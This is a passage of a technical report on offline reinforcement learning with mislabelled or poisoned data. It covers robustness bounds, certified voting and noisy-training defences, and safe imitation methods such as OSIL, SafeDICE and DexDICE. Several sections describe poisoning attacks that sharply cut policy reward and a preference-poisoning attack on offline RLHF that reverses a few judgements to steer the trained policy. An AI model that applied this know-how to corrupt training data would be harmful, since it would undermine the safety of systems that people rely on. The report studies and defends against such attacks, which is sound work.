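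A table for Drone-Run would far exceed this limit. Splitting each of the drone's 17 state numbers and four action numbers into just two ranges gives 2²¹, or about two million, state-action pairs. Four false labels would not necessarily ruin every drone's policy, because the bound describes the hardest problem of a given size, and the problem may be much easier for a network that generalises well between similar states.

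Zhang and colleagues also prove what a learner can achieve. Their method works backwards from the last step of a run and estimates values with a form of regression that tolerates outliers. If the data cover every part of the problem, the loss is at most a term that vanishes as N grows, plus a constant times

(σ + H) × H² × ε/ξ

Here σ measures the random variation in rewards, and ξ measures coverage. In a table, ξ is the share of the records that belong to the least-recorded pair, so ε/ξ is again the largest share of any one pair's records that could be false. More data of the same quality does not reduce this term. If ε exceeds ξ, the bound is useless, because every record of some pair could be false. With the best possible coverage, where ξ is about 1/d, the bound matches the lower bound in d and ε but is larger by a factor of about H².

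Offline data rarely cover everything. A second bound compares the learner with any policy that the data do cover, and its corruption term grows roughly as

H² × d × √(ρε)

In the tabular case, ρ is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. Zhang and colleagues call this ratio κ, but this report uses κ for the cost threshold. The square root greatly enlarges a small ε, turning 1% into 10%.

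This version also requires ε, or an upper limit on it, in advance. It subtracts a penalty from each value estimate. For a pair with a share p of the records, the part of the penalty due to corruption is proportional to √(ε/p). Unlike the penalty in ordinary pessimism, this part does not shrink as records accumulate if the false share stays the same. Zhang and colleagues show that every method needs such knowledge of ε when coverage is incomplete. Without it, any learner whose loss vanishes on clean data will lose at least half of the maximum reward on some corrupted problem, with a probability of at least one in four.

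*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye et al., 2023) measures the total amount of corruption, ζ, over n runs, so a large error counts for more than a small one, unlike in a simple count of false records. In linear problems with feature dimension d, the extra loss from corruption is proportional to ζd/n. This matches the known lower bound, but the method requires ζ to be known in advance.

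### When there are more features than runs

These bounds don't help when d exceeds the number of runs, as it easily can with the features of a large network. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) assumes that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, but doesn't require knowing which ones. In its model, the adversary can alter a share ε of whole trajectories, which fits mislabelled runs well.

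If the data cover the best policy but not everything else, and there are enough runs, the loss is at most about H³√(ρsε). With d = 10,000 features, of which s = 10 matter, replacing √d by √s makes the bound about 32 times smaller. But the regression behind this result is too slow to run on large problems. A faster regression gives a bound of H³√(ρs) × ε^(1/4), where an ε of 1% contributes a factor of about 0.32. Even with the faster regression, one step of the method has no known efficient algorithm.

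Tran and colleagues also found that the type of learner matters. The method of Zhang and colleagues needs a penalty large enough for every state and action, and when nobody knows which features matter, that penalty is so large that the guarantee becomes vacuous. An actor-critic method fixes a policy first and then needs a cautious estimate only of that policy's total value, which is a much weaker requirement.

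Engineers can't use these formulas to set a practical limit on corruption. If H is 100 and every other factor, including the omitted constants, is 1, then H³√ε is below the maximum possible loss of 100 only when fewer than one trajectory in 100 million is corrupt. The bounds are better evidence that corruption does more harm when runs are long, many features are relevant and actions are rarely recorded.

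### Certificates from voting

A certificate is a number computed for one particular trained policy, such as how many trajectories somebody could alter without changing its next action. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, introduced the first such certificates for offline reinforcement learning. COPA trains many policies and lets them vote:

1. Assign each trajectory to one of several groups, by a fixed rule that depends only on that trajectory.
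2. Train a separate policy on each group.
3. In each state, take the action with the most votes.

Adding or removing one trajectory affects one group, and so at most one vote. A changed vote can take one from the leading action and give one to the runner-up, so the number of changes the leader can survive is

K = (votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

with one vote taken off the margin if a tie would go to the runner-up. Suppose 38 of 50 policies vote to brake and 12 to accelerate, and a tie goes to braking. Then K is 13.

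Wu and colleagues count a replaced trajectory as two changes, because the old version may leave one group while the new version joins another. By that count, the car would tolerate six replacements. But their experiments grouped trajectories by states alone, so a trajectory with false labels would stay in its group and affect only one policy. If only the labels are wrong, the same vote should therefore tolerate 13 mislabelled trajectories.

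The theorem starts from clean data, but an engineer can also apply it to suspect data. If the policies trained on a suspect dataset vote 38 to 12 for an action, and no more than 13 trajectories have false labels, correct labels would have led to the same action.

The certificate does not make the action safe. If 38 policies learned to speed from correctly labelled runs that made speeding look worthwhile, the certificate would only mean that they would speed regardless of the mislabelling. Splitting the data also leaves each policy with fewer examples. With 1,000 runs in 50 groups, each policy learns from about 20 runs, and most may have no example of a rare safe manoeuvre.

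Wu and colleagues also tried counting votes over several recent states. In their worked example, six policies split three to three in the current state, so a single change could reverse the decision. Over the last seven states the count is 36 to 6, and the decision survives two changes. This method helped in the Atari game Freeway, where the right action seldom changes between steps. In a highway driving task with 50 policies trained by the standard method DQN, counting votes over four states cut the average reward from 29.05 to 13.43. If a car had to brake suddenly, votes from the states before the danger appeared would outnumber the votes to brake.

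COPA can also certify a minimum total reward by searching every sequence of actions that a given number of changes could cause. The search works only for deterministic tasks with a finite set of actions, and it grows so quickly that Wu and colleagues stopped at 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in the game Breakout.

### Certificates from noisy training

*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search and counts changes in two ways. A trajectory-level change, which represents a fault or an attack during data collection, alters any number of steps in one run and counts as one. A transition-level change alters a single step after collection. If a filter erased 55 violations from one drone flight, that would be one trajectory-level change or 55 transition-level changes.

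Their defence borrows from differential privacy, a technique for training on personal data without revealing whether any one person's record was included. It adds random noise to every update of the network, so that a few records can have only a limited effect on the result. The guarantee takes the form of a factor m, which grows with the number of changes and shrinks with more noise. No outcome of training becomes more than m times as likely after the changes, apart from a small allowance δ. For a policy with an expected return of J and a maximum possible return of B, it follows that

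expected return after the changes ≥ (J − Bδ) / m

If J is 80, B is 100, δ is 0.001 and m is 1.25, the certified return is 63.9. The same reasoning applies to single actions. Suppose 80% of the trained policies choose to brake and 20% choose to accelerate. Ignoring δ and sampling error, braking is guaranteed to remain the most common choice as long as m is below 2.

The table shows how many trajectories could be altered without changing the action a DQN-trained policy chooses, averaged over the steps of a run. The datasets contained 976 trajectories for Freeway and 3,648 for Breakout.

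| Game and method | Average reward | Altered trajectories tolerated | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 1.0% |
| Freeway, medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 6.0% |
| Freeway, high noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 10.5% |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 0.2% |
| Breakout, medium noise | 320.8 | 7.6 | 0.2% |
| Breakout, high noise | 268.4 | 16.9 | 0.5% |

At a similar reward, noisy training tolerated almost six times as many changes as COPA in Freeway but only slightly more in Breakout. Training without noise earned 20.1 in Freeway and 385.4 in Breakout, so robustness came with a clear loss in performance. Averages over a run can also overstate robustness, because a policy can be very stable for most of the run and have no margin at a critical moment.

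Liu, Cullen and colleagues certify that total reward falls by less than half when up to 7.17% of trajectories are altered in Freeway, or up to 2.05% in Breakout. They give COPA's figure for Freeway as 0.008%, which is less than a tenth of one trajectory out of 976. That figure presumably comes from a much larger dataset, so the two Freeway percentages are not comparable.

If these sizes carried over to a drone, they would cover the four false records in the running example, but not a broken sensor that mislabelled a quarter of the runs.

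### Accidents and attacks

Bounds and certificates assume the worst case, such as deliberate poisoning. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who contributes to or processes a public dataset, can train an agent on it, and wants to minimise the final policy's reward. Small changes to 1% of the data cut the reward by 83% to 90% on average, across four learners and four tasks that included simulated driving. A standard anomaly detector did no better on the poisoned data than on clean data.

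That attack altered states and actions, not labels. It severely damaged the performance of plain behaviour cloning, which false labels alone cannot affect, so the performance losses do not show what effect the same number of false labels would have.

*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) compared random changes with deliberate ones. The table shows how much reward a simulated walking robot lost in the setting where deliberate changes did the most harm.

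| Learner | Random changes | Deliberate changes |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 15% | 82% |
| BCQ | 8% | 83% |
| BEAR | 9% | 85% |
| IQL | 2% | 33% |

Most of the damage therefore came from where and how the data changed. IQL's smaller loss fits the earlier finding that weighted cloning is fairly resilient to corrupted data.

Accidental mislabelling can also be severe. A sensor that fails only during one rare manoeuvre puts all its false labels on that action, exactly as the adversary in the lower bound does. Engineers should therefore plan for the worst case when faults have a common cause.

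### No guarantee for the cost limit

None of the bounds or certificates described so far covers a cost constraint. The bounds of Zhang, Ye, Tran and their colleagues cover only reward, and the two certified defences cover reward and the stability of actions.

Part of the mathematics would carry over. The inequality behind the noisy-training certificate also works in the other direction, so for a maximum possible cost of B,

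expected cost after the changes ≤ m × (expected cost before) + Bδ

With an expected cost of 6, an m of 1.5, a B of 200 and a δ of 0.001, the certified cost is 9.2, just under a threshold of 10. For this guarantee to hold, the noise would have to protect every part of training that uses the costs, including the cost critic and the Lagrange multiplier, and the expected cost of 6 would have to be measured correctly. Liu, Cullen and colleagues measured rewards by running their policies 500 times, which is easy in a game but may be unacceptable on a road.

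A cruder check needs only a trusted limit on the number of false records. If an action makes up a share p of the data, a share ε of all records may have false costs, and no cost exceeds c_max, then

true average cost ≤ recorded average cost + (ε/p) × c_max

With an ε of 0.4%, a maximum of 80 and a recorded average of 5, an action is certain to be within a threshold of 10 only if it makes up at least 6.4% of the data. A cautious learner would therefore have to give up rarer actions with the same recorded average, even if they were perfectly safe and every label was correct.

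Work on learning by trial and error treats rewards and costs separately. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) defines one amount of corruption for rewards and another for costs, and *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) surveys methods that limit both lost reward and constraint violations. But these learners keep collecting new observations, which an offline agent cannot do.

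The closest offline result concerns Seldonian algorithms, which release a new policy only if a statistical test on recorded data shows, with high confidence, that it meets a safety condition. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found that some of these methods are extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted records. A NeurIPS reviewer described the danger as an attacker adding trajectories so that an unsafe policy passes the test.

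These safety tests often have to evaluate a new policy using runs of an old one, so they give extra weight to runs the new policy would be more likely to produce. If a policy has learned to copy a mislabelled flight, its safety test would therefore give that flight a large weight. Ozisik and Thomas propose a more robust algorithm and demonstrate it on problems including a grid world and diabetes treatment.

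## Learning from trusted safety judgements instead of recorded returns

Guaranteeing protection against false labels requires information from outside the dataset. A person can supply some by watching a few runs and judging whether they were dangerous. An agent that learns from these judgements instead of the recorded rewards and costs avoids the false labels, but the judgements must be correct and cover every hazard that matters.

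### Inferring a cost from dangerous runs

OSIL, which Burnwal and colleagues published in February 2026, starts with two sets of runs. The small set contains non-preferred trajectories, which earn a high reward but exceed the safety limit by a wide margin. The large, unlabelled set contains high-reward runs with any level of cost, and nobody has marked the dangerous ones. Training has four parts:

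1. A network gives each state-action pair a cost between 0 and 1. It learns by comparing short pieces of runs, five steps long in the main experiments, from the two sets.
2. A second loss term makes the network represent steps from the same piece similarly.
3. A cost critic, Q_c, learns long-term costs from the unlabelled runs, using the network's costs in place of recorded ones.
4. The policy clones the unlabelled runs, with a penalty on high estimated cost.

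For a non-preferred piece n and an unlabelled piece u with total estimated costs C(n) and C(u), the model's probability that n is the more dangerous is

p = exp(C(n)) / (exp(C(n)) + exp(C(u)))

and training minimises −log p. If the steps of n cost 0.8 each and those of u cost 0.2, the totals are 4 and 1 (ignoring discounting), and p is 95%. Some unlabelled pieces are dangerous too, but this does limited harm. When both pieces show the same speeding, raising its cost changes both totals equally and p stays at 50%.

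The policy then minimises the average of

−log π(a | s) + λ Q_c(s₀, π(s₀))

where s₀ is a starting state. The weight λ rises when the policy's first actions look more costly than the recorded ones. If they look costlier by 2 in every starting state, λ is about seven times its base value, and if they look cheaper by 2, it is about a seventh.

The cost threshold κ appears in neither the loss nor the rule for λ, so a user can make the policy more cautious by raising the base value of λ but cannot set a limit of, say, ten violations.

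The loss contains no reward either. Burnwal and colleagues prove that a policy close to the one that produced the unlabelled data earns nearly as much reward, so the method needs unlabelled runs that mostly earn a high reward. Someone has to select those runs, and a falsely high reward could let a poor one in. But it would be one run among hundreds, whereas a return-conditioned policy given a high target reward would imitate it in particular.

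### How well OSIL worked

Burnwal and colleagues used six DSRL tasks and deleted all reward and cost labels before training. For each task, they drew 50 non-preferred runs from the 30% with the highest cost. The table shows the average true cost of each set and how well the learned cost of a run matched its true cost.

| Task | Non-preferred runs | Unlabelled runs | Match with true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
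| Walker2d, speed limit | 616 | 125 | Good |
| Ant, speed limit | 460 | 122 | Good |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 155 | 110 | Partial |
| Point robot, Circle | 248 | 130 | Good |
| Point robot, Goal | 84 | 39 | Partial |
| Point robot, Button | 169 | 85 | Partial |

The experiments compared OSIL with plain cloning of the unlabelled runs and with three methods that also use the non-preferred ones: SafeDICE, discriminator-weighted cloning, and a method that learns a reward from the same kind of comparison. OSIL's costs were close to those of CDT trained on all the true labels, and its rewards were competitive. Averaged over the six tasks, it beat the best of the other methods by a factor of nearly 2.8.

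That factor is hard to interpret because Burnwal and colleagues set zero on their cost scale at CDT's cost and one at the maximum. If CDT had a cost of 20, OSIL 30 and the next method 48, the next method's excess over CDT would be 2.8 times OSIL's, but its cost would be only 1.6 times OSIL's. Matching CDT also does not guarantee safety, since CDT's average cost on Safety-Gymnasium was slightly above the limit in the DSRL benchmark.

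The researchers chose both sets using true returns and costs, so the main experiments included no misjudged runs. They did not add DSRL's false labels, which could have affected OSIL only by changing which runs they chose.

### Subtracting the dangerous behaviour

Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE* (2023), use the same kind of data but do not learn a cost. They treat the unlabelled data as a mixture of safe and dangerous behaviour and subtract the dangerous part. Let d_U(s, a) be how often a state-action pair occurs in the unlabelled data, d_N(s, a) how often it occurs in the non-preferred runs, and h the dangerous share of the mixture. The safe behaviour is then

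d_safe = (d_U − h × d_N) / (1 − h)

Because h is unknown, SafeDICE sets it to the smallest value of d_U / d_N. This assumes that some actions occur almost only in dangerous runs, and that the ratio for those actions equals h.

Suppose 40% of unlabelled drone flights are dangerous. Every flight spends half its steps taking off. Safe flights spend the remaining steps flying slowly, while dangerous flights spend them flying fast.

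| Behaviour | Unlabelled data | Non-preferred runs | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Slow flight | 30% | 0% | 50% |
| Fast flight | 20% | 50% | 0% |

The smallest ratio, 20/50 = 0.4 for fast flight, is the correct value of h. SafeDICE then finds weights that are also consistent from one step to the next, and clones the unlabelled actions in proportion to those weights.

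Discriminator-weighted cloning gets its weights from a classifier. *Discriminator Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* describes a general form of weighted cloning, which minimises the average of

−f(s, a) × log π(a | s)

where f is a weight between 0 and 1. The original method learns f from trusted good runs. Jang and colleagues reversed it to learn from bad ones, and with an ideal classifier their version gives

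f = 1 − g × d_N / d_U

where g is the user's guess at h. A correct guess of 0.4 gives the same result as the subtraction in the table. A guess of 0.1 lowers fast flight only from 20% of the copied steps to 17%. Jang and colleagues tried eight guesses per task and kept the best, which an engineer without a simulator could not do. On the walking robot, the results varied greatly with the guess.

In their main results below, a reward of 100 is roughly the level of the policies that produced the data. COptiDICE had access to all the true rewards and costs.

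| Task | Judged runs | Reward: cloning | Reward: SafeDICE | Violating runs: cloning | Violating runs: SafeDICE | Violating runs: COptiDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 80 | 100 | 100 | 48% | 34% | 6% |
| Walker | 10 | 98 | 100 | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| Quadruped | 50 | 100 | 100 | 38% | 24% | 16% |
| Goal | 50 | 94 | 92 | 38% | 21% | 32% |
| Button | 50 | 89 | 71 | 49% | 30% | 58% |

SafeDICE reduced violations in every task and did better than COptiDICE in three, with far less information. But in Burnwal and colleagues' tests, it was usually little better than plain cloning. They attribute this to SafeDICE assuming that every run is either low-cost or high-cost, when their unlabelled data also contained many runs in between. Jang and colleagues generated their data from one safe policy and one dangerous policy per task, which suits SafeDICE's subtraction.

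### Learning without any judgements

Some methods for demonstrations of mixed quality need neither returns nor judgements. Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, first clone all the data, then clone them again with each action weighted by the probability that the previous policy gave it:

f(s, a) = π_old(a | s)

Common actions gain weight in each round. If 60% of drones in some state fly slowly and 40% fly fast, and each policy fits its weighted data exactly, the share of slow flight rises to 69% in the second round and 88% in the fifth. Fast flight would also reach 88% by the fifth round if it started at 60%.

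The method therefore relies on good actions being the most common. More precisely, its policy moves towards the highest peak in the distribution of actions, so it can learn dangerous actions from a minority of the data if those actions are very consistent. Sasaki and Yamashina acknowledge this limit, and in their tests, errors that always repeated the same action did more harm than random ones.

When errors were suitably random, the gains were large. In one comparison across four simulated robots, where a score of 1 matches the expert, the method averaged 0.75, compared with 0.20 for a single cloned policy and 0.44 for an average of five cloned policies. Training takes about 25 times as much computation as plain cloning.

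Sasaki and Yamashina assume that errors are equally likely in every state. Drivers who speed mainly at one bend violate that assumption. *USN*, a later method for noisy actions, identifies such state-dependent errors as especially damaging to earlier imitation methods.

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) instead assumes that all the demonstrators meant to teach the same task but sometimes made mistakes. During training, the method can replace each recorded action with any other action within a distance Δ, and it looks for a policy that is consistent across the data. For example, with a Δ of 0.3, recorded speeds of 2.8, 3.0 and 3.4 could all become 3.1. Sagheb and Losey tested the method on tasks including air hockey, with data from 20 people, and found that it generally learned better policies than existing offline methods.

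The approach suits clumsy demonstrations better than dangerous ones. Suppose the speed limit is 5, and recorded speeds cluster around 3 and 8. With a small Δ, the fast flights stay fast. Once Δ reaches 2.5, training could move both groups to a speed of 5.5, which is still illegal. A drone that sped down the avenue flew as intended, and neither its speed nor its consistency shows that it broke a rule.

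### A hazard that nobody judged

Judged runs can supply that missing information, but only about the hazards they contain. Suppose 60% of the unlabelled flights are safe, 20% speed and 20% cross a boundary, and all the judged flights are speeding. SafeDICE's rule would estimate h as 0.2 and subtract the speeding flights. The boundary-crossing flights would then make up 25% of the remainder (20/80), up from 20%.

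OSIL has a similar weakness. Boundary crossings would appear only on the unlabelled side of its comparisons, so training would push their estimated cost down. If crossing does not resemble speeding, a policy that avoids speeding could cross boundaries more often.

Published tests mostly don't cover this case. Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE in a small grid world with two kinds of hazard, mixed in different proportions in the judged and unlabelled sets. SafeDICE avoided both hazards, but the judged set still contained examples of both. Burnwal and colleagues came closer when they used dangerous runs with low rewards as the judged set and added low-reward runs to the unlabelled data. Neither OSIL nor the other methods learned a safe policy in either of the two tasks they tried. They attribute this to the judged runs no longer representing dangerous behaviour well enough.

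*DexDICE* uses ten safe runs, ten high-performing runs that may be unsafe, and a large unlabelled set. It scores each state-action pair by how much more common it is in the safe runs than in the unlabelled data, and accepts pairs that score at or above the 1st percentile of the safe runs' scores. It then imitates the high-performing runs within the accepted region. A boundary crossing that appears in no safe run should score low, even if nobody has ever judged such a crossing. The drawback is that a safe manoeuvre missing from the ten safe runs should also score low.

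The method met the cost limit on 31 of the 38 DSRL tasks. The table compares it with cloning the high-performing runs alone.

| Simulator | Reward: cloning | Reward: DexDICE | Normalised cost: cloning | Normalised cost: DexDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.99 | 0.71 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.57 | 0.59 | 1.47 | 0.63 |
| MetaDrive | 0.76 | 0.50 | 1.68 | 0.69 |

In a test on a real wheeled robot, the method reached the goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle, taking 17 seconds on average. A policy cloned from the safe runs alone took 36 seconds and succeeded eight times. The paper also proves that, with high probability, an ideal version never enters an unsafe region, but the proof assumes that all behaviour in the trusted region is safe. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* also depends on trusted good data, because it uses a small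 verified set to weight whole runs.

### When some judgements are wrong

A few random mistakes may do little harm. Suppose 40% of unlabelled flights speed, 58% are ordinary safe flights and 2% are safe flights that brake hard in an emergency. A judge labels 50 flights dangerous, but only 45 are speeding and the other five are ordinary safe flights. Speeding flights still have the lowest ratio of unlabelled share to judged share, 40/90, so SafeDICE's subtraction removes them all. In this idealised calculation, random errors do not reverse the result as long as speeding is more common in the judged set than in the unlabelled data.

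The same number of mistakes is much worse when they fall on one kind of behaviour. If the judge's five errors are all emergency braking, which can look alarming on video, braking makes up 10% of the judged set but only 2% of the unlabelled data. Its ratio of 0.2 is now the lowest, so the subtraction removes emergency braking completely and leaves speeding at 27.5% of the copied flights.

Burnwal and colleagues tested only random mistakes. On the Circle task they replaced 20% of the non-preferred runs with runs drawn from the unlabelled set, and OSIL still did better than the other methods. Its performance fell as they raised the error rate from 0 to 50%.

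Approving a dangerous run is the serious mistake when building a trusted safe set. If one of ten trusted flights speeds throughout, its steps are 10% of the trusted data. A cutoff that rejects only the lowest-scoring 1% would accept most of that flight. *DexDICE* reports that its method tolerates moderate corruption of the safe runs, so a trained network may tolerate such mistakes better than this calculation suggests.

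An attacker could also corrupt judgements deliberately, as with rewards and trajectories. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies a fixed set of human judgements about which of two responses is better. It shows that an attacker can sometimes steer the trained policy towards a chosen target by reversing selected judgements, without adding data. The number of reversals needed grows at least in proportion to how strongly the honest judgements push the policy away from that target, and for some datasets and targets no small number is enough.

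The theory covers a simple class of policies trained directly on preferences, so its bounds do not apply to OSIL's neural cost model. But OSIL also learns from comparisons, and its judged sets are small. One misjudged run among 50 makes about 2% of the comparisons wrong, because OSIL pairs that run with many unlabelled ones during training. An attacker could therefore affect a sizeable share of the training signal by changing very few judgements.

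### What the judgements cost

| Method | What someone must identify | Number in the main experiments | What the rest of the data must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSIL | Dangerous, high-reward runs | 50 | Mostly high-reward |
| SafeDICE | Dangerous runs | 10 to 80 | A mixture of two distinct kinds of behaviour |
| DexDICE | Safe runs and high-performing runs | 10 of each | Broad enough to cover both |
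| Cloning from noisy demonstrations | Nothing | 0 | Good actions are the most common |
| Counterfactual Behavior Cloning | Nothing | 0 | All demonstrators share one aim |

Performance can drop when fewer runs have been judged. On the Circle task, OSIL's performance declined gradually as Burnwal and colleagues cut the judged set from 50 runs to 5, though OSIL still outperformed the other methods. DexDICE performed poorly with only two safe runs.

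To find 50 dangerous runs, a judge who reviews runs at random needs to watch about 125 if 40% are dangerous, and about 5,000 if 1% are. Sagheb and Losey object that such labelling is slow and subjective. Jang and colleagues suggest using existing recordings from vehicles that crashed, but these omit dangerous driving that happened to cause no crash. An easier option is to record examples on purpose. For the robot test in the DexDICE paper, one operator used a joystick to drive ten cautious runs and ten aggressive ones.

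The judge needs evidence other than the faulty label and enough expertise to recognise the danger. A bystander can spot a collision, but judging whether a drone exceeded its speed limit requires measurements.

The amount of reward given up depends on how much more the dangerous behaviour earned than the safe behaviour. In Jang and colleagues' Walker task, the safe and dangerous policies earned almost the same reward, and SafeDICE lost none. In Button, the dangerous policy earned 21.9 and the safe one 8.3, and SafeDICE earned 19% less than plain cloning. Errors in the inferred cost can reduce reward further. OSIL kept costs low in Goal and Button, but earned less reward there than a version given the true costs.

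An engineer who suspects false labels could first seek judgements on the apparently safe runs with the highest recorded rewards. In the running example of 1,000 flights, the four mislabelled flights rank highest among these, so reviewing the top ten would find all four. Those four could then serve as non-preferred examples.
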